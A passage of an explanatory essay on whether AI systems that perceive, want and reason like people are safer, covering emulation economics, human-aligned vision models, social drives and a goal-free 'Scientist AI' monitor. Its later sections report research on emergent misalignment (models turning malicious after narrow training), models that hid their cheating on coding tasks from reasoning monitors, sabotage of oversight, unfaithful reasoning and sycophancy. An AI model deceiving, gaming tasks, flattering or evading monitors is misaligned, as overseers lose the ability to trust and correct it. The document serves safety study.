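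h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This probability is highest when h is 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The author estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would save 0.3 months out of 12, which makes the probability at most 0.9%, but considers 0.3% more realistic. The author also assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety, a 10% chance of a ban if they were useful, and a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if they arrived before the ban collapsed. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million for the $100 million.

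The author concludes that the money is probably not well spent. That depends on what else it could buy, since reducing the risk of losing eight billion people by three in a million is equivalent to saving 24,000 lives, at about $4,000 each. The result also depends heavily on several guesses, especially about the ban. If the ban lasted for decades, emulation could arrive before AGI and without its help, and researchers would have time to find out whether their copies stayed sane and honest.

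## Are AI systems safer when they represent and reason about the world as people do?

An emulated human will probably arrive too late to be the first advanced AI, but developers can make other AI systems more human in particular ways. Whether this makes them safer depends on which part of safety is meant. A safe system should fail in ways that people can predict, have goals that people can accept, and reason in a way that people can inspect. A system can have some of these qualities without the others, just as a bank robber can have a plan that is easy to follow and a goal that is bad.

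### Failures that people can predict

Vision models often judge similarity by features that people ignore. When shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people say the starfish is the odd one out. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that most vision models choose the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, adjusted several networks to match people's judgements better:

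1. They started with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made among pictures of 1,854 objects. From these they estimated how divided people would be over any three of the pictures.
2. They took a large vision network, left its weights unchanged and trained a small addition, x′ = Wx + b. Here x is the network's list of numbers for a picture, and training adjusts W and b until the new list, x′, reproduces people's choices. They called the result the teacher.
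3. They used the teacher to sort more than a million ImageNet photographs into 500 groups. They then drew 10 million sets of three, with two photographs from one group and one from another, and had the teacher estimate how likely people would be to choose each photograph as the odd one out.
4. They trained other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities. A penalty for moving far from their original weights helped the students keep what they already knew.

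The teacher gets its probabilities from the similarity of each pair of pictures, S, which it calculates by multiplying their two lists together number by number and adding up the results. The probability that i and j are the most similar pair is

exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

If the similarity of the fox and the cat is 2 and that of each of the other two pairs is 0, the probability that the fox and the cat belong together is 79%. Because the students learn probabilities, they also learn which comparisons people disagree about.

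The team tested the adjusted networks on new judgements from 473 people. When the three pictures came from very different categories, the original networks chose the same picture as most people 36% to 57% of the time, and the adjusted networks did so 66% to 69% of the time. An individual person agreed with the majority 62% of the time. The networks' uncertainty also matched people's more closely after the adjustment. On these comparisons, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

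The adjusted networks also made fewer mistakes. They learned a category from a single picture better in 32 of 40 comparisons. They all improved on tests that used different subgroups from those in training, as when a network learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. On ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

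These are real gains in robustness, though some may come from copying a stronger network rather than from the human judgements. The result on uncertainty is more relevant to whether mistakes are predictable, as opposed to less frequent, because it suggests that a user could guess which pictures will give the network trouble. A more direct test would ask people to predict a network's mistakes before and after the adjustment. *MAME* reports that vision networks match people on high-level features but process low-level detail differently, so some strange mistakes might remain after the adjustment.

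A little more resemblance can also make a network worse. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, had predicted from information theory that the moderately human-like vision models in their comparison would learn least well from a few examples. Suppose that someone describes a new object to a learner by answering questions such as "is it more like a cat than a truck?" If the learner's sense of similarity conflicts with the speaker's on a fraction ε of such questions, each answer gives the learner only

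C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

bits of useful information. With no conflict, C is 1. If ε is 0.1, C is 0.53 and the learner needs about twice as many answers. If ε is 0.4, it needs about 34 times as many, and at 0.5 the answers are useless. But if ε is 0.9, C is 0.53 again, because a learner that nearly always disagrees can simply reverse what it hears.

They also compared the models' accuracy on unusual pictures:

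| | Five most human-like models | Five nearest the average | Five least human-like models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that usually fool networks | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that resemblance to people is often sufficient for robustness but not necessary. The pattern fits their theory only loosely. The theory predicts that learners do worst at 50% disagreement with people, but the experiment measured distance from the average model, whose disagreement with people may not be 50%. The groups are also small, and the models in them differ in design and training. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each network with its own earlier version, so their experiment is better evidence that resemblance itself helps.

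The right-hand column matters most for safety. A network can do fairly well on unusual pictures without representing them as people do, but if it fails on a third of them, nobody can tell which third by imagining how the pictures look to a person. Human intuition is also a poor guide to some subjects, such as how proteins fold. Sucholutsky and Griffiths think networks for these subjects should match the laws of physics instead.

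### Copying human social drives

A system that sees the world as people do could still have terrible goals. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, therefore wants to copy part of what makes people care about one another. He divides the brain into a part that learns nearly everything from experience and a part that supplies innate rewards and reactions, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate part makes food rewarding to a hungry person, pain unpleasant and being liked enjoyable. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025), he proposes working out how the social instincts operate so that engineers can build something similar.

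Byrnes worries that engineers will one day copy the brain's way of learning and leave out these instincts. Suppose such an AI wanted only to please the people who read its answers. If they asked it how to make a more powerful AI safe, it would write the most convincing plan it could, whether or not the plan would work. Experts already disagree about such plans, so they could not reliably catch a bad one. Byrnes would prefer an AI that took pride in being right even when nobody was checking. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes how some people develop this pride. Their love of a subject gradually becomes part of how they see themselves, and they end up wanting to find the truth and share it.

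It is hard to explain how an innate drive connects to learned ideas. A child has to learn what a teacher is and what a compliment means, so the child's genes cannot contain a detector for the thought "my teacher is proud of me". Yet the thought feels good, so some mechanism must recognise it among millions of unlabelled learned patterns. Byrnes is still trying to work out what that mechanism is.

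Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, review several ways to discover what the brain finds rewarding. One uses dopamine neurons, many of which appear to signal the difference between what an animal expected and what it got:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here δ is the signal, r is the reward, V is how much future reward the animal expects, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If scientists know the other quantities, they can solve for r. For instance, if a monkey expects juice worth 5 and nothing afterwards, and its neurons signal +2, the juice was worth 7 to it. In practice, scientists also have to estimate V, and different dopamine neurons carry different signals that change with the animal's internal state.

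Researchers could also train networks for different tasks and see which best match brain recordings, but this has not worked well so far. In one study, networks trained to predict the next word and networks trained to translate German into English predicted people's brain responses equally well, so the researchers could not tell from the match which goal the brain has. Scores on a standard set of such comparisons for vision had hardly changed in six years.

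Even an imperfect account of the brain's rewards might give engineers useful ideas. Many human drives switch off when satisfied, as thirst does after a drink. Mineault and colleagues apply this to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. If each paperclip were less rewarding than the last, they argue, the AI would probably stop before it caused a catastrophe. That is too optimistic, because an AI that wanted only a million paperclips could still go to extremes to make sure nobody took one.

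They also suggest "AI domestication". An AI would learn in stages that follow evolution, from movement to competition to cooperation, and so develop some of the social mechanisms that let people and dogs understand each other. But wolves have most of these mechanisms too. Dogs are safer largely because people bred the friendlier animals for thousands of years, so the proposal would still need a reliable way to tell which AIs are friendly.

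### Why human motives are no guarantee

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people start wars, deceive each other and seek power. They propose that engineers copy human cooperation but leave out aggression and the desire for power.

The good and bad parts of human motivation may be hard to separate. Byrnes himself thinks that one innate drive, roughly the desire for other people's approval, leads people both to follow moral norms and to seek status. The same desire is also a common reason for lying. When Bella DePaulo and colleagues asked American students in the 1990s to keep diaries of their lies, the students recorded about two a day, many meant to make a better impression or to spare someone's feelings.

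An AI rewarded for approval may learn to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, which the company blamed partly on giving too much weight to users' immediate reactions. Byrnes can fairly reply that rewarding approval is a crude substitute for the human drive, which also makes people want to live up to their own standards in private. But that drive evolved among people who lived together for years and remembered who had cheated them, and nobody knows how it would work in an AI that talks to millions of strangers at once.

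Leaving out human social drives could be worse. People with psychopathy often understand others well but feel little guilt, and they commit far more than their share of violent crime. This is good evidence that social drives restrain most people, but they might not restrain a very powerful AI or emulation.

### When one bad habit spreads

Language models already have something like a character that carries over from one situation to another. For example, GPT-4o turned malicious after Jan Betley and colleagues trained it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the reported rate as about 20% of responses for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues note that the effect is broad, but that some questions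 bring it out much more than others.

Training a model to give bad advice can also cause this, as insecure code does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to give bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on the car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

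The OpenAI team looked for the cause inside the model. They split its activity into 2.1 million features and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most during the training. They added these features to the original model one at a time to see which made it malicious, then checked whether subtracting the same features from the malicious models stopped the malicious behavior. Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which, according to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

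A later experiment makes it more likely that such features cause the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of directions in a model's activity that existed before the harmful training. Blocking these directions throughout that training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model before that training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

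*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, that narrow training wears away the safety training a model received earlier. This cannot fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found just as much of it in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

People do not generalise quite like this. A mechanic who gives bad advice about brakes does not usually recommend robbing a bank. The model behaves more like an author who has decided that a character is the villain. Consistent with this, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the relevant features to web pages about villains and domination. But training models on those pages did not reliably make them malicious, whereas training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. This may be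 because answering a user changes how the model represents its own role, which a story about a villain need not do.

This way of generalising is dangerous because a fault in a small part of the training can affect everything the model does. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. Such broad generalisation can also help developers find problems. Some of the misaligned models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" persona, and the toxic feature sometimes became active before the model's answers got worse. Good behaviour also generalises, and training on about 200 harmless examples undid the effect of the insecure code.

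A model that kept every lesson separate would be harder to corrupt by accident, but its faults would also be harder to find and its good habits harder to extend to new situations. On balance, a character that carries over from one situation to another probably helps developers who test their models carefully. The worrying exception is a fault that spreads without being obvious. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed more deception and more sabotage of human oversight, but no broad malice.

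### A predictor without goals

If human-like goals are risky and unfamiliar ones may be worse, engineers could try to build AI with no goals at all. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural networks, and his colleagues propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events without acting on them. One part would propose theories that fit the data, and another would answer questions by combining what the theories predict:

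P(answer) = Σ P(theory) × P(answer if the theory is true)

One proposed use of Scientist AI is to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose an AI agent tries to change the settings of a power station. Scientist AI assigns a 60% probability to a theory that the change is harmless, 30% to a theory that it has a 1% chance of causing a blackout, and 10% to a theory that it has a 50% chance. The total risk of a blackout is 5.3%, so a rule against risks above 1% would block the change, whereas a system that considered only the most probable theory would allow it.

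The Scientist AI proposal seeks safety by making AI unlike people. People tend to believe what they want to be true, and a language model trained to imitate and please them may develop the same bias. Scientist AI would represent human motives in detail but would have no such motives itself.

Critics object that anyone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would make the most money and then carrying out the answer. They also warn that its predictions could affect events, as when a forecast of a bank run starts one, so training that rewarded accuracy might favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Engineers could ask it to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast, but that would make it less useful. Finally, no computer can add up every possible theory, and an approximation might miss the one that matters, especially when data is scarce.

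Another objection is that an AI that only answers questions will have trouble competing commercially, because companies want AI that does the work. Using Scientist AI to check agents partly avoids this problem. Companies could keep their agents, but they would still have to accept Scientist AI's vetoes.

Narrow systems show that AI can be capable and safe to use without thinking like a person. AlphaFold has no human-like motives, but biologists have good reason to rely on its predictions of protein shapes because it gives a confidence score for each part of a protein and they can check the results in a laboratory. A biologist with bad intentions could still misuse its predictions. It is much less certain that anyone can build an equally trustworthy general predictor.

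### Reading a machine's reasoning

People can read a reasoning model's written steps and look for mistakes and bad intentions before it acts. They can find, for example, the "bad boy" persona.

The written steps may not be the real reasons for an answer, though. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

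Training can make this worse. Also in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often said so in its reasoning. When they penalised it for writing about cheating, it learned to stop mentioning it but often cheated anyway. Developers who penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning may therefore lose their best way of noticing when it misbehaves.

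Written reasoning is more trustworthy when a task is too hard for the model to do without it, because the steps then have to contain information that the model uses. But people may not be able to read those steps. R1-Zero mixed languages when its training rewarded only correct answers, and GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand for the ARC games. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Readable reasoning is one way in which resembling humans clearly makes AI safer, but developers could lose it while making their systems more capable.

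Researchers can also look inside a network, but they may find concepts for which people have no words. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people should invent words for these concepts. To try this, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One new word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

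Both words stand for ideas that people already had. An idea that only the machine has would be harder to name, because people would have to learn it from examples, as the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's chess concepts. Their success shows that people can partly inspect a machine even when it thinks in unfamiliar ways. But each concept took effort to find and teach, and a large network may contain millions of them.

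### Misplaced trust

A system can sound human without reasoning, wanting things or failing as people do. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA in the 1960s, recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it, even though she had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program.

Modern chatbots are much more convincing, and their fluent writing makes mistakes harder to notice. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often language models' answers were correct. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

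People also assume that a machine's abilities go together as a person's do. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan showed people how a language model had answered one question and asked how likely it was to answer another correctly. They then worked out which questions people would trust a model to answer. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger and more capable models sometimes did worse than smaller ones on those questions, because their good answers led people to trust them on too many others.

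Developers can reduce this problem by making a model's errors more like human errors, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did for vision models, or by making its manner less human. Many have instead given their chatbots a human-like persona, even though the chatbots make errors that are hard to predict from experience with people. For example, people reasonably expect a colleague who apologises for a mistake to remember it next week, but a chatbot that apologises just as well may have no record of the mistake in its next conversation.
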